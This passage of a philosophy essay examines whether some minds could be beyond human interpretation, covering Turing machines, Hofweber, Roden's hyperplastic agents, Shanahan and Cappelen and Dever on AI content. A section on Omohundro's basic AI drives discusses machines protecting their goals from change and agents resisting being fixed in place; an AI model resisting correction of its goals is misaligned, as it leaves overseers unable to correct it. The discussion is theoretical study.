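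The second half of this dilemma isn't convincing. An alien's thoughts might have a natural explanation that other aliens can follow and humans can't, just as eclipses have a natural explanation that no chimpanzee can follow. To rule this out, Deutsch has to show that thinkers can differ only in speed and memory, and for this he relies on the idea that brains, like computers, are universal machines.

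### What a universal machine can do

In 1936, Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time. A finite table of instructions specifies what the machine writes, which way it moves, and which state it enters next, based on its current state and the symbol it reads. Turing proved that one such machine, the universal machine, can simulate any other. Given a tape containing a description of another machine and that machine's input, it reproduces every step the other machine would have taken.

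A person with a pencil and enough paper and time can carry out any computation that a universal machine can. So if an alien's thinking consists of computation, a person could work through all of it by hand. This is a difficulty for Fodor and Chomsky, because a universal machine has a fixed structure and can still carry out any computation. Having structure therefore does not always mean having limits that matter.

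However, a mind can carry out the steps of a computation without understanding them. Some universal machines are very small, such as one the computer scientist Yurii Rogozhin described in 1996, which has four states, six symbols and only 22 instructions. Each instruction is a response to a pair of signals, and a patient trainer might be able to teach a rat all 22. With the right levers and an enormous supply of tape, the rat could then compute prime numbers and still be unable to solve Chomsky's prime-number maze.

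The philosopher John Searle made a similar point about people in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following English rules for manipulating the characters. Some critics replied that the man and his rulebook together form a system that understands Chinese. Even if they are right, the man doesn't understand Chinese. Someone who worked through an alien's thoughts with a pencil might likewise help produce understanding without having any. They would be like Nozick's Martians, who could predict the stockbroker without understanding him.

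Logicians have shown that a few basic operations are enough to build a computation of any complexity. In *The Modularity of Mind*, Fodor (1983) warned that this gives us no reason to think a mind could build one by learning. A human brain might have all the basic operations needed to compute what an alien computes, and still be unable to learn the alien's concepts from its own.

Deutsch can answer that people do much more than follow rules, because they invent and criticise explanations. This is a better reason for optimism than anything about Turing machines, since people who had never heard of an electron arrived at the concept of one. But Turing's theorem neither proves nor disproves this claim about human creativity, and the recorded successes necessarily involve only things that humans were able to explain.

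### A mind too long to read

Deutsch's remark about speed and memory raises a different possibility. An interpretation of some creature might be too long for a person to take in, even if it contained only concepts that humans can learn, so that a person could understand any page of it.

A typical reader gets through about 250 words a minute. Ten bits a word is a generous allowance for English, since the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that each letter carries only about one bit. Eighty years contain about 42 million minutes, so a person who read from birth until their eightieth birthday without stopping would take in

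> 250 × 10 × 42,000,000 ≈ 10¹¹ bits

This comes to about 70,000 books of the length Dennett had in mind, at 300 words a page. If the shortest adequate interpretation of a creature were 10¹² bits long, no one could read it all, because that would take 760 years of nonstop reading, or over 2,000 years at eight hours a day.

The reader would also forget most of the interpretation of the creature. In 1986, the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated that people retain about a billion bits over a lifetime. On that estimate, reading a record of everything another person had learned would take about nine months without sleep. The interpretation would be a thousand times longer than that record.

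How long an interpretation must be depends on what the reader already knows. People can understand a friend without nine months of reading because they are so alike that each can fill in most of the other's mind from their own. Members of the creature's species might likewise need only a sentence to know what it was thinking, while a human would need the full 10¹² bits.

This limit is unlike the rat's, which comes from lacking a concept. A linguistics essay in Inference distinguishes what people know about arithmetic from the memory they need to use it. Someone who can't multiply two twelve-digit numbers in their head still knows what multiplication is, and can find the answer on paper, which would be no use to the rat. *Epistemic boundedness*, a 1993 paper, adds other sources of limits. For example, a mind might be able to follow an explanation that it would never have thought of. Humans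 might therefore fail to interpret a creature whose thoughts they could easily follow if somebody explained them.

### Groups, summaries and machines

If one person can't read the whole interpretation, about thirty people reading eight hours a day could divide it among them. Mathematicians already do something similar. About a hundred of them wrote the proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of certain symmetries, and it fills more than ten thousand pages. Few if any people have read it all, but mathematicians generally regard the result as known.

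If someone asked why the creature had moved to higher ground, one of the readers could find the belief and the desire that explained it and tell the others. That seems enough for humans to have interpreted the creature, since we can understand another person without holding all of their beliefs in mind at once. But it works only if each part of the interpretation makes sense without too much of the rest. If an extreme form of holism were true, and the content of every belief depended on all the others, each reader, with only a tenth of the text, might understand none of the beliefs.

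No summary could be fully adequate, because the shortest adequate interpretation is 10¹² bits long. A summary could still be very useful. A thousand-page biography of Napoleon leaves out nearly everything he believed, but its readers still learn a good deal about what he wanted.

A short description can also be unhelpful. Computers have worked out perfect play for every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, and some of the wins take more than 500 moves. The rules of chess and a short program are enough to generate all this, so its shortest description might fit on a few pages. Reading those pages would not help anyone see why a particular move wins. An adequate interpretation of a creature therefore has to be something a person can use, not just the shortest text from which a computer could work out the creature's beliefs.

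Suppose instead that a computer stores the whole interpretation and answers questions about it. Vlerick and Boudry argue that people can possess a true theory that none of them can grasp. They say humans can then represent the facts but are *psychologically closed* to the theory. Vlerick thinks we should judge the reach of human thought by what people can do with such help. He compares this to flight, which humans achieve in aeroplanes though they can't do it by flapping their arms.

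The comparison with aeroplane passengers only partly holds. A person in an aeroplane is in the air, but a person using a computer that understands something may not understand it themselves. Whether they do depends on the computer's answers. If it replies that the creature is climbing because it expects a flood, the person now knows what the creature believes, even though the rest of the theory is in the machine. If every answer is a million pages long, or uses concepts that nobody can learn, humans would have an interpretation that they could not understand.

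Size alone would probably not make a creature radically uninterpretable, as long as people could interpret it in pieces. But a commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* argues that finite memory limits which concepts and theories people can entertain. Writing down the steps of a long multiplication helps because each step makes sense by itself. If grasping a single alien concept meant keeping a thousand connected ideas in mind at once, writing them down might help a human no more than a printed list of primes would help a rat. The rat's inability to understand primes may itself be due to limited memory.

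### Facts that humans cannot express

The philosopher Thomas Hofweber has argued both for and against the view that some facts lie beyond human concepts. In *Ineffable facts, deep ignorance, and the sub-algebra hypothesis* (2021), he asks why minds that evolved in one particular environment should be able to represent all of reality. His example is a squirrel living on the window sill of an unemployment office in Athens, surrounded by facts that it cannot represent. Facts that humans cannot express might be just as common, and not confined to special subjects such as art or consciousness.

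Hofweber (2018), in *Intellectual Humility and the Limits of Conceptual Representation*, proposes what he calls the *sub-algebra hypothesis* to explain why we never run into things we cannot express, if they are so common. An algebra, roughly, is a collection of things with operations that never lead outside it. The even numbers form a smaller algebra inside the whole numbers. Someone who knew only even numbers, and could only add and multiply them, would never come across an odd one. Similarly, denying or combining things we can express only gives us more things we can express. Hofweber concludes that we should be humble in metaphysics, which is about reality as a whole, but not in ordinary inquiry.

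Interpreting a creature looks like ordinary inquiry, but it could reveal a limit of human thought. If the creature could represent facts that humans can't, those facts would affect what it did, and humans could see the effects.

All this depends on an assumption that Hofweber (2016) thinks we have good but not conclusive reason to reject. The assumption is that when people talk about facts in general, they are talking about a collection of things that exist independently of their language, some of which their sentences might miss. On the view he prefers, such talk only generalises over what our own sentences state. "Everything Kurt said is true" saves us from saying that if Kurt said it was raining, it was raining, and if he said the earth moves, the earth moves, and so on for every sentence we have. The claim that there are facts humans cannot express would then amount to this:

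> Either snow is white and humans cannot express that snow is white, or the earth moves and humans cannot express that the earth moves, or ...

Every part of this endless sentence is false, because each part expresses the thing it says humans cannot express. So humans can express every fact. Hofweber (2017) calls the result a form of idealism because it makes human minds in particular central to reality, though it does not imply that human minds created the stars.

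Similar reasoning seems to rule out alien beliefs that humans cannot express. If an alien had such a belief, then either it would believe that snow is white, which humans cannot express, or it would believe that the earth moves, which humans cannot express, and so on. Again, every alternative is false. If this works, it is a very quick argument against radical aliens that requires no assumptions about interpretation.

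Hofweber's argument probably proves too much. A chemist in 1750 could have used it to show that there were no facts beyond the English of the day, although there were plenty about electrons. Hofweber could reply that people in 1750 were capable of learning the word "electron", so humans could express those facts all along. But then the endless sentence must cover everything people could learn to say, and it isn't clear why it should stop there. A Neptunian could write a similar sentence in its own language, and one of its parts might be true. Hofweber can object that we could make no sense of that part, but a squirrel's inability to make sense of "unemployment" doesn't show that there is no unemployment.

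Pruss (2025) distinguishes the ability to think a fact from the ability to single it out in words. He imagines a fact that only God can think. God also thinks all of its infinitely many consequences, so we might have no way to specify that fact rather than one of the others. Human thoughts are easier to single out, for instance as the main fact someone was thinking about at a certain moment. If an alien also thought about one thing at a time, we could refer to the thought it had at noon without being able to express it.

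## What would an uninterpretable agent be like?

We can accept that human thought has limits without knowing what sort of mind would lie beyond them. Roden tries to describe one in *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability* (2015). He calls an agent *hyperplastic* if it can change any part of its structure or how it works, as finely as it likes, and remain able to act and to change itself in this way again.

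If the taste of milk brings back unpleasant memories, a human might need hours of therapy to break the association. A hyperplastic agent would find the parts of its brain (whatever it uses to perceive, think and control its behaviour) that store the memories and cut their links to the taste. It could change any of its other beliefs or values in the same way.

Roden argues that such an agent would have no use for the idea of belief, and that nobody could interpret it. His argument depends on Davidson's theory of how minds fit into the physical world.

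### Mental events without mental laws

Davidson proposed this theory, *anomalous monism*, in 1970. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* gives the argument in roughly these steps:

1. Some mental events have physical causes or effects. Rain can cause a belief that it is raining, and a decision can cause an arm to rise.
2. Whenever one event causes another, a strict law covers the two. A strict law has no exceptions.
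3. There are no strict laws by which mental events could predict or explain other events, or other events could predict or explain them.
4. So every mental event that has physical causes or effects is itself a physical event.

The first three claims seem to conflict. If rain causes Kurt's belief that it is raining, a strict law must cover the rain and the belief, but there are supposed to be no strict laws about beliefs. Davidson answered that one event can have several descriptions. Someone who flips a switch may also light a room and alert a burglar, and Davidson counts this as one event. A law applies to events only when they are described in the right terms. Since only physics can be expected to have a complete set of strict laws, Kurt's belief must also have a description in the language of physics.

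In Roden's example, Helen sees blood in the kitchen and comes to believe that somebody has murdered Justin. Some law of physics covers what happened, but that law is not stated in terms of blood or murder. The theory is a form of *monism* because it treats every event as physical. It is *anomalous* because no strict laws apply to mental events when we describe them as beliefs, desires or decisions.

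Davidson's reason for the third claim was that we attribute beliefs by asking what makes the most sense of a person as a whole. Suppose neuroscientists have found the same pattern of brain activity in everybody who believed that a murder had taken place, and they now find it in Helen, who is humming as she wipes up some blood and puts two steaks in the pan. We would probably conclude that she thinks the blood came from the steaks, and that the pattern doesn't always accompany beliefs about murder. Davidson thought that evidence of this kind could always overturn a proposed law linking brain activity to beliefs, because nothing in physics corresponds to making sense of a person.

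This is a plausible account of how people attribute beliefs, but it doesn't prove that there are no such laws. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Davidson was really asking how far we must rely on our own, perhaps parochial, standards of rationality to explain what others do. If those standards are parochial, the lack of laws might come from how we describe agents rather than from the agents themselves.

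### Why the agent would stop talking about beliefs

Roden applies the theory to hyperplastic agents like this:

1. Each of the agent's mental states is also a physical state.
2. For any belief or desire it has, the agent can make a physical change that would remove it.
3. The agent does not change itself at random. It has what Roden calls an *Agenda*, which includes staying alive, staying hyperplastic and whatever else it is trying to achieve.
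4. There are no strict laws linking physical states to mental ones, so the agent cannot reliably work out what a physical change would do to its beliefs and desires.
5. So its Agenda cannot be a list of beliefs and desires to keep or acquire. It must list states that the agent can infer from its physical make-up.
6. The agent cannot rely on purely psychological predictions either. It cannot assume that it will go on believing that Lima is the capital of Peru until it finds evidence against this, because it might delete the belief first.
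7. So the concepts of belief and desire are no use to the agent for predicting itself, or to anyone else who tries to predict it.
8. Radical interpretation depends on charity, which is a principle about what people believe. So nobody could radically interpret the agent.

If humans became hyperplastic, they would stop talking about beliefs because such talk had become useless, even if nobody had shown that beliefs don't exist. Roden calls this outcome "instrumental elimination".

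He accepts that the argument works only if Davidson is right, or nearly right. Some philosophers think science could reduce psychology to physics without laws linking the two. Others might reply that what Davidson noticed about psychology is true of every science, in which case the agent could predict its beliefs about as well as it could predict anything else.

### Predictions without strict laws

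Even if Davidson was right, step 4 seems to need more support. McGinn, in *Are There Psychophysical Laws?*, distinguishes strict laws from generalisations that hold only with a certain probability or when other things are equal. Davidson denied only that there are strict laws about the mind. People often change their own minds and other people's without relying on strict laws. An anaesthetist can predict that a drug will make a patient unconscious, although it occasionally fails.

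The milk example seems to rely on this kind of prediction. The agent has to know which structures go with the unpleasant memories and expect that cutting the links will help. If it couldn't predict the psychological effects of any alteration, it would have no reason to cut those links rather than others. Anomalous monism also applies only to propositional attitudes, not to sensations such as pains and tickles, so it doesn't rule out the agent predicting that milk will stop tasting unpleasant.

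Roden replies that rough generalisations are reliable only for creatures whose basic design stays fairly constant. A hyperplastic agent is "protean", so what it learns about itself under one design may not hold under the next. A forum post, *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood*, gives this some support, arguing that a highly capable mind changes deeply and that nothing in it, including its conceptual scheme, lasts unless it has to.

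This is a reasonable reply, but it makes the argument depend on how much the agent actually changes, and an agent that could change itself every day might rarely do so. Suppose its alterations remove one belief in a thousand each day, chosen at random. After a year, it would still have about 69% of its original beliefs, and an interpreter could get to know it about as well as they would a person. If it lost half its beliefs each day, fewer than one in a thousand would be left after ten days. There is no sharp line between these cases, so a hyperplastic agent's interpretability would be a matter of degree.

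The agent could also undo an alteration or test it beforehand. Davidson held that the mental *supervenes* on the physical, which means that two events alike in every physical respect must also be alike mentally. So the agent could save a complete record of its structure, and if it disliked the results of a change, it could restore the old structure and expect most of its old beliefs back. It couldn't count on getting back every one, because Davidson thought that what a belief is about depends partly on the believer's history and surroundings. To learn about an alteration before making it, the agent could try it on a copy of itself, make no further changes to the copy for a month, and interpret the copy in the ordinary way.

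The part of the agent that carries out a change has to stay the same until the change is finished. It could change next, as two robot arms might take turns rebuilding each other, so no part has to stay the same forever. But an agent that changed every part at once would have nothing left to guide the change.

### A reason to leave goals alone

Roden got the idea of hyperplastic agents from a 2008 essay by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who expected self-altering machines to be much more stable than hyperplastic agents. In Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro says that such machines will want to be clear about their goals. A machine that wants to play both chess and checkers has to decide how much each matters. It can record this decision in a *utility function*, which gives each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is.

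A machine with clear goals usually has a reason to protect them. If it wants to win at chess, it can foresee that it would win fewer games if it cared only about checkers, so by its present standards it has a good reason not to make that change. Omohundro allowed for exceptions. In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), he imagines criminal machines that agree to add obedience to the law to their goals to avoid imprisonment. But these machines change their goals to serve goals they already have, so anyone who knew those goals and the threat of imprisonment could have predicted the change.

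An agent might have a stable but very odd goal. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that, with some caveats, almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. An agent that spent centuries painting asteroids blue would puzzle us, but we would know something about what it wanted.

Roden can answer Omohundro with step 4. To protect a desire, the agent has to know which physical changes would preserve it, and Roden thinks it cannot know this. It might therefore destroy its goals by accident even though it wants to keep them. But a cautious agent that saw this danger would leave the relevant parts of itself alone, and others could then interpret it. Goertzel writes in *Goals That Grow Back* that people have talked for sixty years about what happens to a mind's values when it rewrites itself, but seldom seriously. He attributes part of the problem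 to abstract arguments about idealised agents, and both Omohundro's argument and Roden's are of this kind.

Roden might also say that the agent can protect its goals by writing them on its Agenda in non-psychological terms, perhaps as code. But interpretation doesn't depend on how an agent stores its goals. If the code reliably steers the agent towards winning at chess, Dennett would say that it wants to win at chess. Even without such added goals, every hyperplastic agent tries to survive and to stay hyperplastic, so we could expect it to resist if somebody threatened to fix its structure permanently. This prediction tells us very little about the agent, but we make it by attributing a desire to it.

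### Useless beliefs and missing beliefs

An agent might have beliefs even if it changed so quickly that nobody could predict anything from them. Similarly, each molecule of air has a position even though nobody forecasts the weather by tracking each one. Roden concludes only that talk of beliefs would be useless for such an agent.

Philosophers who tie belief to interpretation have reason to doubt that an uninterpretable agent would have beliefs at all. Dennett thought that a thing is not a believer if its behaviour is never predictable from the intentional stance. Davidson thought that beliefs come in networks and are mostly consistent, and an agent that replaced most of its beliefs every few seconds would hardly have a network. By Davidson's standards, the agent would probably have no thoughts, so Roden cannot use his philosophy to show that there could be an agent with thoughts that nobody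 can identify. Fodor, who never held that beliefs depend on interpretation, could allow that the agent had sentences in an inner language that changed too fast for anyone to follow.

The argument also concerns only predictions. Even if an agent has different beliefs by this evening, we could still explain what it is doing now by what it believes now. Roden claims that attributing attitudes would be no better for understanding hyperplastic agents than for predicting them. He could defend this by saying that interpretation takes time. Kurt's interpreter had to watch him in many kinds of weather, and if Kurt had redesigned himself between observations, what the interpreter learned on Monday might not have applied on Tuesday. Lewis's investigator would not have this problem, because he would know all the physical facts about Kurt on Monday, including how Kurt would have behaved that day in any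 weather.

Roden says that to understand themselves, hyperplastic agents would have to use "an entirely different idiom", in which they described states they could infer from their physical structure. He concludes that we could not understand these agents "without abandoning the conceptual framework we currently use" to understand one another. He doesn't show that humans could never learn the new idiom, which would be a much stronger claim.

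An engineer might give up that framework and learn the new idiom. If the idiom assigned an unfamiliar kind of content to the agent's states, she would have found a new way to interpret the agent. If it assigned no content, she could still predict what the agent would do and explain how it worked, but she might have failed to interpret the agent only because it had no thoughts to identify.

### Thinking without sentences

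Another candidate is the community of posthumans in Roden's 2012 essay who share a wordless medium of thought. People with such a medium might stop needing language. If Davidson and Brandom are right that people must learn a public language to have propositional attitudes, the descendants of these people would eventually lose the attitudes too. Roden thinks it would be misleading to call this an enhancement, because these beings would have lost a central human capacity as well as gained a new one. Some of them might keep enough of the old capacity to hold a limited conversation with us.

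Posthumans whose thoughts are not made of sentences would not obviously be hard to interpret. Maps are not made of sentences either, and people read them easily. A map of 100 towns shows 4,950 distances, one for each pair of towns. Each could be stated in an ordinary English sentence, though nobody would want to read the whole list. People also often understand things they cannot fully put into words. An interpreter who found something like a map in a posthuman's head could redraw it, or use it to find the way to one of the towns.

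Davidson's interpreter would make no progress with these posthumans, because the method begins with sentences a speaker holds true, and these posthumans would have no such sentences. Dennett's interpreter could begin with their behavior. If they stopped using a road soon after a landslide blocked it, we could say that they knew about the landslide. Since a map can be accurate or inaccurate, the interpreter could also apply something like charity by assuming that most of a posthuman's map was accurate and looking for the place it fitted.

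A harder case would be a creature that thinks in a medium that can't be accurate or inaccurate. A melody can be cheerful or dull, but it isn't true or false of anything. If the creature thought in something like melodies, and these guided what it did, it might have no contents for an interpreter to find, like the basic minds that Hutto and Satne describe.

Roden earlier compared humans after Vinge's Singularity to rats, which cannot understand justice or public transport because they lack refined propositional attitudes. But humans already think partly in pictures and maps, so wordless thought would probably be less foreign to us than sentences are to a rat. If we couldn't understand posthumans, the reason would more likely be what they thought about, or how much they had to keep in mind at once, than that they thought without words.

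### Experience without a self

Vinge also suggested that posthuman minds might have no sense of a self that lasts through time. Roden defends this possibility by drawing on the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who argues that human experience is centred on an embodied self in a moving present. Metzinger thinks it has this structure because a person's senses and muscles all belong to one body. A conscious cloud of interstellar gas or a swarm of small machines scattered over a continent would not have such a body, so its experiences might be radically impersonal.

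Nobody can imagine experience without a subject, and philosophers influenced by Kant have often denied that it is possible. Kant held that human experience requires a subject who combines what the senses provide into a world of objects. But as Roden notes, Kant also allowed that there could be thinkers who knew things directly, without senses. Roden infers that experience without a subject is at least conceivable. He thinks our failure to imagine it may reflect the nature of human experience more than the nature of experience in general. That is fair, but it only removes an objection and gives no reason to think a cloud of gas could be conscious.

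Roden worries mainly about ethics. A creature with no sense of itself might be unable to regard its life as going well or badly, and people who value personal autonomy might find nothing in it to respect. But a creature can lack a self and still be easy to interpret. Roden discusses Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which software that exchanges bids and requests has replaced conscious individuals in the economy. Anyone who could read a bid would know what the software was trying to buy. Roden also mentions the Borg from *Star Trek*, a collective whose members have lost their individual powers of reflection but whose goals viewers have had little trouble understanding.

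An interpreter would have to be more careful in attributing thoughts about oneself. In 1979, the philosopher John Perry described following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, who turned out to be him. He had known all along that somebody was making a mess, but he stopped looking only when he thought "I am making a mess". A mind without a self might never have the second kind of thought. If a swarm moved some of its machines away from a fire, it might be wrong to say that it wanted to protect itself, but we could still say that it wanted to keep those machines from burning.

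### Shanahan on minds nobody could detect

In *Conscious Exotica* (2016), the cognitive roboticist Murray Shanahan compared possible minds by how much they behave like humans and how capable they are of consciousness. His "conscious exotica" are creatures that are highly conscious but very unlike us. Some might be so unlike us that no investigation could reveal they were conscious.

Shanahan's response came from Wittgenstein. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagined that everybody has a box with something in it that they call a "beetle", and that nobody can look into anyone else's box. The boxes might contain different things, or nothing, and people could go on using the word exactly as before, so the contents don't contribute to the word's meaning. He thought the same would be true of words for sensations if sensations were wholly private. In fact, people learn and use these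 words in a shared life, where they can see one another wince and cry.

If that is right, the claim that a creature has experiences nobody could ever detect does not describe a hidden fact, and the claim that it has none is just as misguided. Shanahan thought we should ask instead how people could get to know the creature. They might study how it works, find ways to meet it in a shared world and interact with it for a long time. They may or may not then come to talk about it as they talk about one another.

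In two later papers, Shanahan applied this approach to conversational AI. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) asks whether it could ever make sense to call a chatbot conscious if it is only playing a part. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) asks what time and selfhood could be like for a system without a body. The program may do nothing between messages, and may be holding many other conversations meanwhile. Shanahan concluded that trying to describe its point of view stretches the language of consciousness to breaking point and leaves something like emptiness in the Buddhist sense. Because these systems write fluent English, we may find it easy to say what they appear to believe, but very hard to identify who, if anyone, holds those beliefs.

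Shanahan's approach works well against the idea of an experience that only its owner could ever know about. It is less effective against the idea of radical aliens, who might share a way of life and a language. When one of them reported a sensation, the others could compare the report with that alien's behavior, just as humans do. Wittgenstein's argument concerns what is private to one individual, so it doesn't rule out a practice that is public among aliens but inaccessible to us.

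### An agent nobody could recognise

The idea of a hyperplastic agent led Roden to his dilemma about unrecognisable agents. In 2018 he set it out as an argument between Scylla and Charybdis, two sea monsters from Greek myth. Scylla says that hyperplastics are agents even though we could never recognise them as such. Charybdis finds this absurd because she doesn't see how a concept could cover things nobody could apply it to.

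Charybdis is wrong about concepts in general. The concept of murder covers murders that nobody will ever discover. We can talk about these murders as a group without being able to identify any of them, because we know what makes something a murder. So we can conceive of an agent that we couldn't recognise, as long as we can say what would make it an agent.

Roden's earlier test was *functional autonomy*, the capacity to use the world in order to survive. A cloud of gas that steered itself away from exploding stars over billions of years would pass this test. Humans might die out before it completed a single turn, and until then they would think it was ordinary gas. We might also learn about an agent from others. If the Neptunians agreed with us about every agent we both knew, and told us that a certain nebula was an agent too, we would have some reason to believe them even if we could never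 see why it was one.

Scylla has more trouble with the hyperplastic agent itself. Roden defines it as something that can change anything about itself without ceasing to be an agent. To know what it keeps through these changes, we already have to know what being an agent involves. If it involves having some stable purpose, somebody could in principle discover that purpose. If it involves nothing in particular, a turbulent cloud of hot gas might qualify, since every part of it also keeps changing. If we called the cloud an uninterpretable agent, we would only be choosing to apply the word "agent" to it.

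Roden objects that Charybdis's view ties agency to human practices, which are a poor guide to a future that may have no humans. He adds that requiring serious agents to take part in a language or a culture would rule out hyperplastic agents, but also almost all animals. These are good objections to measuring agents by human practices, but they don't help Scylla, because a standard of agency could be independent of human practices and still exclude a thing with no purposes.

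### Did Roden change his mind?

In 2012, Roden held that there were no grounds for expecting posthumans to be radical aliens. Three years later, he argued that hyperplastic agents would be "radically uninterpretable" if they were possible. In a 2016 post quoted by Synthetic Zero, he went further, writing that "we have reason to believe that there might be radical aliens". He also said that acting independently of humans would not by itself make posthumans unintelligible. By 2018, he sounded more cautious again, describing hyperplasticity as an "ideal limit" that might be impossible in worlds like ours. He said he had introduced it to shake people's confidence in their ideas about agents, not to prove anything.

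Taken literally, Roden's 2012 and 2016 claims conflict. In 2012 he argued that there are no facts about what humans are essentially unable to understand. If that is right, nobody can have reason to believe that there might be radical aliens. To accept both claims, Roden would have to drop the mention of essences from his definition of a radical alien.

He could do this without giving up his objection to human essences, because the later argument doesn't assume that humans have an essence. On that argument, the obstacle lies in the hyperplastic agent, which cannot use beliefs and desires to understand even others of its own kind. We could therefore accept both that humans have no essential limit on what they can understand and that attributing beliefs would be useless for understanding certain agents. But "radically uninterpretable" would then mean only that Davidson's method fails. Humans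 might still understand the agent in some other way, as Roden's remark about a different idiom suggests.

The two positions are harder to reconcile in practice. Roden argued in 2012 that nobody could judge posthumans in advance, so people who wanted to judge them had an interest in creating them or becoming posthuman themselves. If some posthumans may be radical aliens, creating posthumans might not help, because people could live alongside them for centuries and still have no idea what they wanted. People who became posthuman might come to understand them, but might by then have lost the standards they had meant to use to judge them. By 2018, Roden accepted something close to this, writing that we cannot deliberate about becoming posthuman without "pre-empting our deliberation".

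## Could machines have contents that humans cannot express?

Nobody has built a hyperplastic agent, but people already use machines whose outputs seem meaningful and whose workings are very unlike a brain's. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, argue that such machines could have *alien content*, content that humans do not have and so cannot put into words. They also think that people could find ways to communicate with these machines, so they are not arguing for radical aliens.

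### Patients, birds and the weather

In one of their examples, people in a community have begun to die younger and nobody knows why. Researchers feed medical records, weather reports, court rulings and traffic data into a data-mining system. It identifies one crucial factor, whose instances include some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent spell of high pressure. The factor may be a parasite that biologists could name, or there may be no English word or phrase, however long, that groups these things together as the system does.

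People would at least know that the system was classifying things, and they might learn the category from enough examples. A map-making system that could redesign its own methods would be harder to understand. It might adopt an unfamiliar geometry and merge distances, dates and political relations until nobody could recognise its output as a map. Even a system that printed English sentences might not have familiar content. If a credit-scoring system prints "Lucie is high risk", something still has to give the output that meaning.

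Cappelen and Dever give two reasons to doubt that an interpreter can always find some translation, as a follower of Davidson might answer. The interpreter might see that a machine was sorting things intelligently but find no human category that matched its sorting. Or the interpreter might be unable to start, because radical interpretation involves looking for beliefs and desires, and a machine might have none.

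The first reason shows that translation could fail, but people might still learn the machine's categories, as Sankey's linguist learned Alien. The second describes content without a mind. If the data-mining system has no beliefs or desires, humans may be unable to say what its outputs mean, but there is no thinker they are failing to understand. A machine that pursued its own goals would be a better candidate for a radical alien, but an interpreter would also have more evidence, since the machine's actions would indicate what it wanted.

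### What could make a machine's outputs mean something?

*Metasemantics* is the theory of what gives a state or expression its content. On one popular theory, "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because a chain of uses leads from today's speakers back to him. Cappelen and Dever think that if people had ignored the chain and used the name for whoever best fitted their own descriptions, its reference would have depended on those descriptions instead.

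A machine's content might similarly depend on facts that don't help determine ours. Much of the text used to train GPT-3, an early large language model, came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Perhaps what GPT-3 means by "snow is white" depends on how Common Crawl extracts and stores text, in a way that humans can't fully understand. Cappelen and Dever offer this as an illustration of an alien metasemantics and don't argue that it is true.

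Such theories need some limit, or anything could mean anything. Suppose Alex claims that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing. Beth objects that the rock has no beliefs or intentions and doesn't take part in any conventions. Alex replies that those matter only for people, and that a rock gets its meanings from the position of its quartz crystals.

Cappelen and Dever answer Alex by comparing meaning with a recession. A recession is a slowdown in economic growth, so people without money could have one if they bartered less, but their all needing haircuts wouldn't count as one. Similarly, if contents are truth conditions, whatever fixes them must be able to explain why two outputs are true in different circumstances, which the position of the crystals can't do.

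This answer assumes that we know what kind of thing the contents are. When we don't, Cappelen and Dever suggest asking what contents are for. They propose that names refer through chains of use because people use names to pass on information about distant things they know little about. They call this kind of explanation *meta-metasemantics*, since it explains why certain facts fix meanings.

They apply it to an imaginary machine that guides the world economy. The contents of its outputs are supposedly probabilities assigned to strategies in certain games. The games the machine simulates and the way stock markets react to its outputs fix these contents. If attributing them helps us assess how well the machine guides the economy, they serve one of the purposes that contents serve for us. That gives us a reason to count them as contents, even though they sound bizarre.

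If humans and a machine had no such job in common, we could look for common ground at a higher level still, by asking why contents have the jobs they do. Cappelen and Dever see no limit in principle to how many levels we might have to go up. They leave open what it would be like to deal with beings who had no common ground with us at any level.

### Does alien metasemantics refute interpretationism?

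If the rules of a web archive could determine what a machine means, the machine's contents would not depend on whether any human could make sense of them. That would count against the version of interpretationism that requires every thinker to be interpretable by some possible human.

Other versions can accommodate it. When speakers rely on a chain of uses, the best interpretation of them takes the chain into account, so an interpretationist can agree that different facts matter for different speakers. An interpreter who knew how the archive worked could take that into account too. The interpreter might have to be another machine, but Davidson's argument does not show that the interpreter must be human.

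The test that rules out the pet rock also limits what the argument can establish. We have reason to accept an alien metasemantics only if we can see how the resulting contents would serve a purpose we recognise, so we would already understand something about the contents in any case we could identify. A machine might have contents that served no such purpose, but we would have no better reason to say so than Alex has to say that the rock speaks. The same problem arose for Roden's Scylla, with agents that nobody could recognise.

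### "Ouch" and "gloobish"

Cappelen and Dever describe two ways to communicate with a machine that has contents we lack. The first is *bridging*, which means finding a content of our own that does a similar job. For example, "ouch" expresses pain without stating anything, whereas "I am in pain" is a statement. Neither translates the other, but a listener who treats them as equivalent will usually understand well enough. People might interpret a machine's outputs the same way if they knew what job those outputs did.

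The second, *integration*, is to acquire the alien content ourselves. We could define "gloobish" as whatever feature the machine detects when its red light flashes. But this would teach us very little, just as someone who knows no Greek learns nothing about the *Iliad* by defining "iliadic" as whatever its opening words mean. It would be better if "gloobish" had the same meaning as the machine's signal, much as a person who knows no physics can use "quark" to talk about quarks by relying on physicists.

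Cappelen and Dever doubt that we could rely on a machine in this way, because we may have to regard it as *knowing* about the subject. Even if we could borrow the machine's word, we would still have to learn its concept. A person who relies on physicists, for example, can talk about quarks while hardly understanding what they are.

### A log of a machine's thoughts

Chalmers proposes working out a machine's attitudes from computational facts about it, including its structure, the strengths of its internal connections, its current activity and its history. He calls the aim *thought logging*. A second system would use these facts, along with any relevant facts about the machine's surroundings, to keep a running list of the machine's attitudes. For a chess program, the list might include the goal of winning, an 80% degree of belief that a certain queen move will win, and the goal of making that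 move.

This is Lewis's problem about Karl with computational facts in place of physical ones. Nobody could collect all the useful facts about Karl. Engineers can record nearly everything that happens inside a program, but they still need a theory of which states have which contents. Chalmers notes that most theories appeal to *information* (what a state tends to correlate with) or *use* (what the state leads the system to do).

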